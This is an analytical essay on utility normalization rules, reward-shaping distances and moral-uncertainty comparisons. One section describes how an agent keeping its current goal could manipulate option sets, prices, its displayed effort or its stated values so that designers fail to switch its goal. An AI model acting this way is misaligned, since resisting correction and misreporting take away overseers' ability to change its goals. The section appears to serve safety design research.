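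The variance rule fails when the irrelevant detail affects only some situations. Suppose the agent has an even chance of facing the four options or a different choice, where u is always 0 and v is either 0 or 10. A unit of v then counts for 0.64 units of u. If somebody tosses a coin only when the agent faces the four options, this rate falls to 0.51. With enough irrelevant details of this kind, the rate would fall almost to zero. Armstrong calls this a big worry because the world is full of such details, like the colour of the ink in a proposal. An agent could not safely leave them out of its calculations.

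The range rule meets all six conditions, but adding an option that nobody would choose can still change the rule's choice. If we add an option worth −10 under u and 0 under v, the range of u doubles. A then scores 0.7 and C scores 1, so the agent switches to C. Armstrong points out that every rule has this problem if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one function decide everything. Any such rule is also vulnerable to lying.

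The range rule also requires the agent to find its best and worst policies. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* pointed out that searching every policy is often impractical, and favoured variance because an agent can estimate it from a sample. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also favours variance, arguing that it gives every theory an equal say.

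### The permutation argument

The choice of rule sometimes makes no difference. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, starts with two equally likely functions, u and v, where swapping pairs of options turns one into the other. Nothing distinguishes the two functions, so the agent should maximise u + v.

He then extends this to functions that aren't mirror images and have unequal probabilities. His example has five options. After some rescaling, u and v have the same list of values, −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, in different orders. We can picture five boxes with fixed contents worth these amounts. The agent then has a single utility function for the boxes and is unsure which option opens which box, rather than which utility function is right. This is ordinary uncertainty about the consequences of an action, so if p is the probability of u, the agent should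 maximise p × u + (1 − p) × v. All five individual rules give this answer, because each calculates N from the list of values alone.

In a comment, Cotton-Barratt suspected that Armstrong had made a hidden assumption, since he had turned a kind of uncertainty that nobody knows how to handle into one that everybody does. He guessed that the assumption was in how Armstrong matched options to boxes, and that a different matching would usually give a different recommendation. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same recommendation.

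Armstrong's reply is correct, because changing the labels on the boxes doesn't change the value of any option under u or v. But he makes a hidden assumption earlier, when he rescales the functions until their lists agree. Someone who thinks v matters ten times as much as u would write its values as −10, 5, 20, 30 and 35, and no single set of boxes would fit both functions. The preferences themselves don't rule out this scale. So the argument works only for someone who already accepts that functions with the same pattern of values have the same amount at stake.

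It also applies only when rescaling can make the two lists of values agree. In the four-option example, u has one high value and three low ones, while v has two high values, so no rescaling makes them agree and the rules can give different answers.

### Rewards that arrive step by step

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward at each step instead of one number for the outcome, which leaves more room for arbitrary choices. In potential shaping, the designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward, where γ is the discount factor.

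Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 10 for a yard, 20 for a workshop and 0 for a store. An agent that starts in the yard, goes straight to the store and stays there gets 0 − 10 = −10 from shaping. If it goes through the workshop, it gets 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 for the first move and −20 for the second. Discounting turns the −20 into −18, so the total is again −10. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general case. Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so shaping changes every policy's total by −Φ(starting state).

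Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it is also the only kind of added reward with this guarantee in every environment, apart from the usual freedom to choose the zero and unit. Single steps can still earn positive amounts, like the 8 above.

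Shaping is more likely to cause problems when the agent's reward changes partway through. If the designers shape only the new reward, the starting state is wherever the agent is at the change. Without compensation, the agent loses 20 if it is in the workshop at that moment and 10 if it is in the yard, so it has a reason to wait in the yard. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward removes this incentive because the forecast it subtracts includes the shaping.

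To compare two reward functions, we first have to remove any shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this by putting each reward into a standard form. Let L(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random state, and let M be the average of L over all states. The standard form of a reward R is

R(s, a, s′) + γL(s′) − L(s) − γM,

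where a is the action. If the designers raise the potential of s by 1, the reward for leaving s falls by 1. But L(s) also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts it, so the two changes cancel.

The EPIC distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps. It is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 if their standard forms are exact opposites. Since calculating a correlation involves subtracting each mean and dividing by each standard deviation, EPIC uses the variance rule, applied to single steps rather than whole policies. It also puts u and 10u at a distance of 0, which removes one difficulty with Pettigrew's idea of giving distant values less weight.

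*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards, computed by putting each reward into a standard form, dividing it by a measure of its size, and measuring how far apart the results are. The standard form also treats as equivalent some rewards that EPIC treats as different. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 for reaching them give every policy the same expected total as rewards of 5 and 5. One permitted measure of size is the best policy's expected total minus the worst policy's, which is the range rule applied to policies.

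Two rewards have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the second reward. Skalse and colleagues show that the worst possible loss under the first reward, as a share of that reward's range, lies between two fixed multiples of the STARC distance. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss for EPIC, but it depends on the size of the reward numbers, which may be large even when all policies earn nearly the same total. Skalse and colleagues show that no fixed multiple of the EPIC distance limits the loss as a share of the range.

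One experiment compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same measure of size. Using the sum of absolute values instead of the usual square root of the sum of squares, both to divide the rewards and to measure the distance between them, raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The choice mattered far more for EPIC's standard form. Using the largest value for both steps, with a weighted version for the division, lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

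These distances are also hard to estimate. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimates did put the tested rewards in the expected order.

Later work has focused on these practical problems. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages become unreliable when most steps are missing from the data. Their method adds further averages to the standard form to compensate. They avoid STARC because its best versions require estimates of how much each state is worth, which take a lot of computation.

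*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) avoids choosing a unit by comparing how rewards rank the agent's possible histories. Two other recent methods fix only the zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes anchoring a reward by giving a chosen action, such as doing nothing, a known value in every state. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a normal form in which no reward is above zero. Multiplying the original reward by ten also multiplies the normal form by ten, so the unit is still arbitrary.

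A small distance between two rewards doesn't mean they're equally good for training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots and revises them after seeing the results. On ten manipulation tasks, three of the four methods produced rewards at an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Yet the correlation between this distance and the rank of the trained robot's score was −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks. Gleave and colleagues had found that EPIC predicted how well training worked. The newer scores measured task success after limited training, so they also depended on how easily the robot could learn from each reward, which EPIC doesn't measure.

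## What each rule gives the agent and its designers a reason to do

A normalization rule calculates the exchange rate between two utility functions from an option set. Anyone who can change the option set before the calculation can change the exchange rate without altering either utility function. An agent that still follows u has a reason to shift the rate in favour of u, and designers who want it to adopt v have a reason to shift it towards v.

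The choice between keeping a goal and switching is especially easy to influence. When there are only two options, N(u) is the gap between them, or half that gap, under each of the five individual rules. If u and v disagree about which option is better, the normalized gain under one function offsets the normalized loss under the other, so an agent that weights them equally is indifferent until a well-chosen third option is added to break the tie.

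In the four-option example, A is worth 10 under u and 2 under v, B is worth 0 under both, and C and D are each worth 0 under u and 10 under v. The table shows what happens if someone adds either a bad option, worth −10 under u and 0 under v, or four more copies of A.

| Rule | Options added | N(u) | N(v) | Score of A | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | None | 10 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.00 | A |
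| Range | The bad option | 20 | 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | C |
| Variance | None | 4.33 | 4.56 | 2.75 | 2.20 | A |
| Variance | Four copies of A | 4.84 | 3.67 | 2.61 | 2.73 | C |
| Mean to best | None | 7.50 | 4.50 | 1.78 | 2.22 | C |
| Mean to best | Four copies of A | 3.75 | 6.25 | 2.99 | 1.60 | A |

The bad option doubles the gap between best and worst under u, so the range rule gives each unit of u half as much weight. A's lead over C under u now counts for 0.5, less than the 0.8 by which A trails C under v.

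The four copies of A, by contrast, help v under the variance rule and u under the mean-to-best rule. Most of the options now have the same value under v, which lowers v's standard deviation and gives each unit of v more weight. Under the variance rule, that is enough to make the agent switch to C. Under the mean-to-best rule, the copies raise the average value of u, so its best option is only 3.75 above the average. They also lower the average value of v, so its best option is 6.25 above the average. Each unit of u therefore gains weight, and the agent switches to A.

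### Threats that nobody has to carry out

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong suspected that the range rule would leave a utility function open to extortion, because the rule takes the worst possible outcome into account. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of an ordinary threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's savings, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob refuses, Alice must either spend $500 for nothing or back down.

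Under the range rule, Alice could make a threat without this risk. Suppose she wants the agent to choose C, and announces that if it chooses B she will destroy goods worth 10 under u. The agent would not have chosen B anyway, but if it believes her, the value of B under u falls to −10, the range of u doubles, and the agent switches from A to C. She hasn't demanded anything, and she won't have to carry out the threat because the agent still doesn't choose B.

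*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes extortion as a demand backed by a threat of harm, even harm that is costly to the extorter. According to the post, extortion differs from an offer of trade mainly in the default, meaning what would happen without the deal. The range rule has no default and measures from the worst option, whether a threat or the weather makes that option bad. To make the agent ignore threats, the designers would need a separate rule about which bad outcomes to leave out.

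The designers can use the same trick too. If k is 1, keeping the goal yields 1000 paperclips and no staples, while switching yields 500 of each. Giving the agent a shredder that could destroy all its paperclips doubles the range of u from 500 to 1000. Switching then scores 1.5, compared with 1 for keeping the goal.

The agent can respond by acquiring the means to destroy 1,000 existing staples. The range of v then grows from 500 to 1,500, so switching scores only 0.83 and the agent keeps its goal, which is worth almost 500 paperclips to it. Neither side wants to destroy anything, but under this rule both gain by making destruction possible.

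The worst-to-mean rule has the same weakness. In the four-option example, the bad option raises N(u) from 2.5 to 10, and the choice changes from A to C. The mean-to-best rule weakens a threat, because one bad option among a hundred lowers the average by only a hundredth of the harm. A threat of a hundred times as much harm would offset this if the agent believed it.

### Copies, nominations and the random baseline

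Copying an option doesn't affect the range rule, because the best and worst values stay the same. Under the mean-to-best rule, the reward for copying has no limit. If 97 of 100 options are copies of A and the others are B, C and D, the best option is 0.3 above the average under u and 7.86 above it under v. Each unit of u then counts for about 26 units of v, and further copies would raise this number.

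Under the variance rule, an agent that follows u has a reason to make copies of options that have equal utility under u but very different utilities under v. With one A, 50 copies of B and 49 of C, the standard deviation of u falls to about 1, while that of v is about 5. One unit of u then counts as much as about five units of v, up from about one in the original example.

An agent may not need copies if it can influence the probabilities that define a random choice. The mean-to-best rule selects C when a random policy chooses A a quarter of the time. If the probability of A exceeded 7/19 (about 37%), with the remaining probability divided equally among the other options, the rule would select A. An agent that acts by typing could raise this probability by giving A a shorter command, which random typing would produce more often.

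The commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* who favoured sampling also warned that methods that list all possible actions or policies are open to "adversarial enumeration", where somebody exploits the rule by choosing what goes on the list. But sampling only helps if the people or programs drawing the sample have no interest in the result.

Copies are useless under the random dictator rule, but the followers of a function can still gain if they get to nominate the option that the dictator would choose for it. Suppose a fifth option is worth −10 under u and 9.9 under v, which is 0.1 less than C is worth under v. If the followers of v nominate it instead of C, N(u) rises from 5 to 10, while N(v) rises only from 4 to 4.05. A and C used to tie at 2.5, but C now wins by 2.47 to 1.49, so the followers of v get C and never have to accept the option they nominated.

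### Moving the price of the currency

If a dollar has the same value under every utility function, the agent can change the exchange rate by changing what a dollar buys. Suppose again that a dollar buys wire for 50 paperclips or 20 staples. A staple then counts for 2.5 paperclips, so the agent would accept a switch that replaces 500 paperclips with 500 staples.

Suppose the agent already has the wire for its last period. Before the calculation, it drives up the price of paperclip wire until a dollar buys enough for only 10 paperclips. A staple then counts for half a paperclip, and the agent keeps its goal. It could get the same result by making staple wire much cheaper. The designers have the opposite incentives and could subsidise paperclip wire to make the agent accept the switch.

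Scaling people's utility functions so that an extra dollar has the same value for everyone favours the rich. An extra dollar usually adds little to a rich person's utility, and dividing their utility function by this small number gives each unit of it a large weight.

The value of a small share of everything the agent owns is harder to manipulate, but the agent can still change it by choosing what to own. If it exchanges its spare paperclip wire for staple wire, that share will produce fewer paperclips and more staples. Each paperclip will then count for more, so an agent devoted to paperclips has a reason to stock up on materials for staples. If effort is the currency, the agent can make paperclips more slowly than it is able to. An agent that appears able to make 250 paperclips or 500 staples in a period gets a rate of half a paperclip per staple, when its true rate is one to one.

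### Lying about what is at stake

If the designers can't inspect the agent's utility function and have to ask the agent what it values, or infer this from its behaviour, the agent can also mislead them about u. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem among people who report their own utilities.

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the usual reasons for putting everybody's utilities on one scale, one of which is strategic. If a rule allocates goods to maximise total reported utility, somebody who reports the highest number for every item gets everything. Normalization prevents this because multiplying all of one's numbers by a thousand has no effect. People can still lie about how much they value one item relative to another.

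Under the range rule, a person can gain by misreporting their utilities, as an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) can show. Two people choose among three options. The first person's true normalised utilities are 1, ½ and 0, and the second person's are ⅓, 1 and 0. The totals are 1⅓, 1½ and 0, so the second option wins. But if the first person claims that the second option is as bad as the third, its total falls to 1 and the first option, which they prefer, wins.

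When a rule takes N(u) from what somebody says they would pay, they can gain by understating the amount. In the four-option example, under the mean-to-best rule, an agent that follows u would pay 7.5 units to replace a random choice with its own. If it says it would pay only 3.75, each unit of u counts for twice as much and the agent gets A instead of C. Armstrong admits in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* that this approach rewards lying, but thinks the problem is unavoidable in bargaining.

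Lying is riskier for people who don't know what the others want. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed that the variance rule resists strategic distortion, in some circumstances, when the followers of one function don't know the others, though Armstrong says he didn't fully understand the result. The four-option example suggests why ignorance might make lying harder. The variance rule selects A, but followers of v could get C by claiming that A is worth 0 under v, C is worth 10, and B and D are worth 5 each. After normalization, these values make the gap between A and C as large as possible, and C wins by 2.83 to 2.31. To choose this lie, the followers of v would need to know that A and C are the two options in contention.

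Followers of v need to know u to tell this lie safely. Suppose u instead gives B a value of 10, C and D a value of 4, and A a value of 0. Honest followers of v would get C, their favourite. If they told the same lie, they would get B, which they falsely rated at 5 but which is worth nothing to them.

*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) proves a similar result for a rule that divides at least three goods among people. The rule scales each person's reported values to the same sum and gives each good to whoever has the highest scaled value for it. A lie is safe if it can never leave the liar worse off and sometimes leaves them better off. Someone who knows nothing about the other reports has no safe lie. For instance, someone who wants only one good can lie only by moving value from that good to others, which makes them less likely to get it. But knowing just one other person's report can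 make a lie safe. A change of goals involves only one other function, v, which the agent will know if the designers have explained what they want.

Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, asks what happens when everyone can lie. People who want to divide some goods each report a utility function, and the range rule picks the division with the highest total. Sobel considers the divisions a market would produce if everyone had equal income and acted on their true preferences. With some constraints on these markets, each such division can also result from reports where nobody would gain by changing only their own. Under certain conditions, these are the only stable results in which nobody randomises. So widespread lying can still lead to a stable division, but it may differ from the division with the highest total under honest reports.

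### Should power affect the unit?

An agent can also change its option set by becoming more capable. If a factory can make at most 500 paperclips or 500 staples, the range rule gives a paperclip and a staple equal value. If the factory becomes able to make 5,000 staples, a staple counts for a tenth of a paperclip, although neither utility function has changed. An agent that follows u therefore has a reason to get better at making staples before the calculation, and to avoid getting better at making paperclips.

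A critic told Armstrong it was strange that an AI would learn different values from two people who were identical except in their abilities. Suppose somebody cares about total happiness in the universe and also about something with steeply diminishing returns. An equal share of the world's resources would give them one part in eight billion. If they controlled everything instead, the range of the first utility function would be eight billion times as large, but the range of the second might only double.

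Armstrong replied that the range rule is meant to include the effects of power. It measures how much u gains when someone working against u starts working for it. If that person is about to program a powerful AI, the gain is huge and the rule should count all of it. His reply explains what the number measures, but not why more power should change how a person trades off their own values. The agent also still has a reason to choose its abilities for their effect on the unit.

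### Freezing the unit or calculating it again

The designers could prevent most of this by calculating the unit before the agent can act and never changing it. But a frozen unit goes out of date, as it did for the agent that found more wire. Suppose a staple counts for one paperclip when the designers freeze the unit, and the agent later finds a way to make 5 million paperclips in the time it takes to make 500 staples. It will then almost ignore staples.

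If the designers recalculate the unit when they change the utility function, a staple counts for 10,000 paperclips. This accounts for the agent's progress, but an agent that expects the recalculation has a reason to hide its method or avoid learning it, and to influence when the change happens.

Armstrong gives an extreme example of how much the date can matter. One function will be 0 or 1 depending on what happens in the next day, and after that nothing can change it by more than one part in ten billion. The other will be 1 if somebody performs the same action every day for ten years, and 0 otherwise. Today both have a range of 1. In two days, if the person has kept up the routine, the second function's range is still 1 but the first's is at most one ten-billionth. Each unit of the first function then counts for at least ten billion times as much as it did.

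Armstrong concluded that normalization should happen once, at a specific time. The critic replied that we would almost certainly regret the result, which suggested a flaw in the idea. Armstrong thought any rule based on differences in future expected value would have this problem. He said choosing an ideal moment in the past wouldn't avoid it, because somebody would still have to pick the moment.

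Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care*, raises a related problem with agreements that people make before they know the facts. He considers a model by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in which moral theories can trade votes like members of a parliament. A theory that values creating as many lives as possible would give up votes in a small universe to get more in a large one. If our universe then turns out to be small, the theory has little influence. Freezing a unit before we know the size of the universe has a similar effect. The theory gets almost all of our effort if the universe is much larger than expected, and almost none if it is much smaller.

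A compromise is to fix the set of options and use it for each new utility function. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls a rule narrow if it calculates the unit from the options in each decision, and broad if it uses all the decisions somebody might face. Its preferred rule is a broad one that weights these decisions by their probabilities before any evidence comes in. Buying a shredder wouldn't change this calculation, because it already includes the possibility of having one.

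The paper also shows that narrow rules can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to three goals. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. When the agent faces only two options, each rule gives each goal the same influence, so the agent chooses the option that most of the goals rank higher. Two goals rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Someone who offers the agent one swap at a time could charge it a small fee for each and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

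With a broad rule, somebody still has to choose the list of decisions and their probabilities. A list that covers paperclips and staples may also be useless for a goal the designers think of later. If the new goal is to make nails, and nails don't appear on the list, every option has the same value, N(v) is zero and the rule gives no answer.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving each set of values a share of the resources now and leaving most of the bargaining for later, when people may understand the problem better. An agent can split wire equally between paperclips and staples without an exchange rate. But the later bargain will still need one, and the delay gives everyone more time to influence it.

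### Why other options have to matter

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) use that name for the range rule and study it as a way of combining people's preferences. They begin with a quotation that explains why such a rule can't ignore options that nobody will choose.

Suppose Ana prefers x to y and Ben prefers y to x. To tell from their preferences alone whose preference is stronger, we need to know how each compares x and y with something else. For example, Ana might accept a large risk of a third outcome z to get x instead of y, while Ben might accept only a small risk of z to get y. According to the quotation, such a comparison must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, Arrow's condition that the choice between x and y should depend only on people's preferences about x and y.

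Brandl and Brandt's example violates this condition. The first person prefers the first option to the second whether the second is worth 0 or ½, but the group's choice between them changes. The difference between 0 and ½ shows up only in comparisons that involve the third option.

Arrow proved that if a rule respects unanimous preferences and meets this condition, one person must decide everything. Brandl and Brandt explain that in 1977 Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended the result to people who maximise expected utility, when there are at least four options. Allowing only two levels of utility, such as acceptable and unacceptable, avoids the problem, because the group can then rank options by how many people find them acceptable. But an agent with such a utility function could not prefer 1,000 paperclips to 500 and also prefer 500 to none.

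Brandl and Brandt propose another solution, which drops expected utility and counts how many people prefer each option. This wouldn't help an agent with two utility functions, because two functions with equal weight cancel whenever they disagree, and otherwise the function with more weight always determines the choice.

Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's condition so that an option can be ignored only if everyone considers it exactly as good as something that remains available, which may be a lottery. They prove that only the range rule satisfies this condition together with their other weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. This fits the four-option example, where copies of A made no difference to the range rule but the bad option did.

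Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls Arrow's condition an unfortunate idea to impose on ethical methods of combining preferences, and says that many others agree. This view is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much people care, since other options provide the evidence, but it is less reassuring when an agent can create those options or lie about them.

Freezing the option set prevents the agent from creating new options, but the agent can still lie about the existing ones. The designers could settle for a rule that protects against only some lying agents. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) defines a rule as strategyproof if no voter can benefit by lying about their preferences, and studies a weaker condition that requires this only for voters whose utility functions belong to a chosen set. Designers who can't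 inspect an agent's utility function would have trouble checking that it belongs to the set.

The designers could also choose the exchange rate themselves, without calculating it from anybody's preferences. Changing the option set would then have no effect, but the agent would have a reason to influence the designers' choice. Exact compensation removes both incentives because it compares each utility function only with a forecast in the same unit.

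## The same problem between moral theories

An exactly compensated agent needs no exchange rate because it follows one utility function at a time. Someone unsure which of two moral theories is true has to consider both in the same decision, so they need either an exchange rate between the theories or a way of deciding without one.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The most popular approach, according to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. For each theory, we multiply the option's choiceworthiness by the person's credence in the theory, which is how probable they think it is. We then add the results and pick the option with the highest total. With a credence of p in one theory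 and 1 − p in the other, this means maximising p × u + (1 − p) × v, where u and v now measure choiceworthiness.

Supporters argue that we already handle uncertainty about facts this way. Someone who thinks a mushroom is probably safe still leaves it alone, because poisoning would be much worse than missing a meal. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts usually comes with a shared scale, as when a gambler measures every outcome at a casino table in dollars. They think this weakens the analogy but doesn't refute the approach.

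Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong under average utilitarianism, but not doing it is wrong under total utilitarianism. Neither theory determines which wrong is greater.

If we scale total and average utilitarianism so that they agree about a world with one person, then in a world of eight billion, giving everybody one more unit of wellbeing counts for eight billion under total utilitarianism and one under average utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism then determines the answer to almost every question about population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we instead scale them to agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines almost every answer.

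A theory that someone holds at 1% can dominate in the same way. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, describes Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Let us say that the family has four members and that one lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as L deaths are under utilitarianism. Lying then gains 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 and loses 0.01 × L, so she should lie only if L is below 396. In general, the number of people she saves has to be greater than L/99:

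| Deaths that one lie counts for | People she must save to justify lying |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,102 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | About 10.1 billion |

In the last row, Sophie should not lie even to save everyone alive. Her credence in the absolutist theory would have to fall to about four in a trillion before she could lie to save her family. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

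### Equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a rule that doesn't favour any theory in advance. Their principle of equal say is that theories with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over a person's decisions. They admit that this is vague and try to make it precise.

They use it first to reject the two rules based on the mean, which can give a theory and its mirror image different units. Suppose 99 of 100 options are worth 0 under both of two theories, and the last is worth −100 under the first theory and 100 under the second. The mean-to-best rule gives each unit of the first theory 99 times as much weight as each unit of the second, and the worst-to-mean rule does the reverse.

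MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the range rule because of Sophie's case. Her utilitarianism ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Under the absolutist theory, a lie takes her from the top of that theory's range to the bottom, so the range rule makes it as bad as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. Saving four people covers about four twenty-billionths of that distance. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million. The three find this conclusion incredible. The range rule depends only on the two extremes, however few options come near them.

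The variance rule accounts for how rare the extremes are, but it may still forbid Sophie to lie to save four people. Suppose half of all options involve a lie, one in a million reaches a utilitarian limit, and the rest are worth about 0 under utilitarianism. The standard deviation is then half a lie under the absolutist theory and ten million lives under utilitarianism. A lie counts for 2 standard deviations and saving four people for 0.0000004, so the 1% theory still easily outweighs utilitarianism. With the other assumptions unchanged, the rule permits Sophie to lie only if fewer than about four options in 10^16 reach the limits. The example counts against the range rule, but it supports the variance rule only if extreme options are that rare.

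### Two arguments for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't rest their case on examples. Their main arguments give equal say two mathematical meanings.

In one argument, a theory has no say if it is indifferent between all options, and more say the further it is from indifference. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point, with the value of option A on the horizontal axis and the value of option B on the vertical axis. Theories with no say lie on the diagonal, where A and B have equal value. A theory that gives A −4 and B 1 is about 3.5 from the diagonal, while one that gives A 3 and B 4 is about 0.7 from it. To give the theories equal say, we rescale them until these distances are equal.

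The distances are proportional to the standard deviations, which are 2.5 and 0.5. This holds for any number of options, so equal distances mean equal variances. But the result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead take the largest difference on any single option, the same argument leads to the range rule. If we add up the differences on all the options, it leads to a rule that equalises the average distance from the median option. The three philosophers prefer straight-line distance because it treats every direction alike, but they admit that this choice isn't obviously correct.

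Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that somebody's vote will decide an election. A moral theory's equivalent is the chance that a tiny increase in its credence would change a decision. Roughly, in a choice between two options that differ by g under the theory, a little extra credence matters only when the other theories are almost evenly balanced, and the chance of this is proportional to g. Giving every theory the same chance of being decisive therefore means equalising the average gap between two random options, which is the mean difference rule.

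But some decisions matter more than others. Under utilitarianism, deciding whether a million people die matters more than deciding whether somebody gets a pinprick. When the extra credence changes the decision, the gain by the theory's standards is g, so the expected gain is proportional to g². The average of g² over random pairs of options is twice the variance, and equal expected gains therefore require equal variances. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove a general version of both results and prefer the one that counts gains. They tentatively conclude that equalizing variance is the best rule of this kind, since it is the only one that both arguments support.

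All of this requires a probability that each option will come up. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the person's prior, meaning their credences before any evidence. They avoid present credences because these change whenever the person learns something or makes a decision, and the exchange rate would change with them. Someone might then choose A while knowing that they would later wish they had chosen B, only because the rate had changed.

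### Can we be unfair to a theory?

A critic could say that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, so a theory under which little is at stake should have little influence. The broad form of the variance rule, which uses one unit for all decisions, partly allows for this. A decision about lying can then have low stakes under utilitarianism and high stakes under Kant's ethics. But the rule still requires all theories to have the same spread of value overall.

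That requirement can seem wrong when two theories largely agree. Suppose they agree about people, but only one of them also counts animals. If effects on animals have three times the standard deviation of effects on people, and the two are independent, then counting animals makes the total standard deviation √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, times as large. The variance rule divides by the standard deviation, so a human life counts for about a third as much under the theory that includes animals. It would be more natural to say that a human life matters equally under both theories and that more is at stake under the one that includes animals.

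MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say reflects how they really compare. They reply that it can be useful even if it doesn't. If a true exchange rate would make a theory with a tiny credence determine every decision, someone might reasonably choose to act on a normalised rate instead. And if there is no true rate, people still need some principled way to decide. This reply works better for those who think no true rate exists, because those who believe in one would be acting on numbers that they think misrepresent what is at stake.

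The comparison also depends on which options we count. Under the absolutist theory, a lie is worth 2 standard deviations if half of the options in a person's prior involve lying, and about 10 if only one in a hundred does. Two people with the same credences in the same theories could use rates that differ by a factor of five because they started with different expectations about the choices they would face. Fixing the prior stops the rate from changing over time, but it doesn't explain why one person's lie should count for more than another's.

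Few people could work out their own prior over every possible option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing which choice is correct, and that how to find it in practice is a separate question.

### Looking for a rate in what theories share

Some philosophers base the exchange rate on something the theories have in common. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys several such proposals. Jacob Ross looks for two possibilities that the theories don't disagree about and uses the difference between them as a shared unit. Christian Tarsney uses shared sources of value. For example, pleasure might be good in itself under both theories, and beauty under only one. We could then scale the theories so that pleasure counts equally under both. In the example with animals, this would give a human life the same weight under both theories.

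In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney calls his proposal modest because it applies only to classes of theories that share strong enough principles. It doesn't help compare a theory under which only happiness has value with one under which only virtue does.

Theories can also have more than one value in common, and the comparison between them then depends on which value we hold fixed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a chicken's life is worth as much as a human's and that a human's is worth a million times more. If we give a human life the same value under both hypotheses, it is worth about twice as much as a chicken's on average. If we instead give a chicken's life the same value under both, a human life is worth about 500,000 times as much. Both hypotheses assign value to both kinds of life, so we need a reason to fix the value of one kind rather than the other.

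MacAskill argued in 2014 that degrees of choiceworthiness might be real quantities, like electric charge. People can measure charge in coulombs or faradays, but the choice of unit doesn't change which object has more. If so, some exchange rate between moral theories would be correct, but we would still need a way to discover it.

In Stefan Riedener's constructivist account, a comparison between moral theories is the result of ideal deliberation, guided by norms for forming beliefs, about what somebody ought to do given their uncertainty. No exchange rate between theories exists independently of the people who need one. He argues that this account assumes less about what exists than some alternatives do, because it doesn't require a moral quantity comparable to electric charge.

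Suppose Sophie is sure, after careful reflection, that she ought to lie to save four people. Then a lie must count for less than 396 deaths. If she is also sure that she shouldn't lie to save one person, a lie must count for more than 99. She can then use this range in harder cases. The method makes good use of firm judgements, but it does little to help someone uncertain about every case, and it could give different rates to two people with the same credences.

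### Comparing without theories

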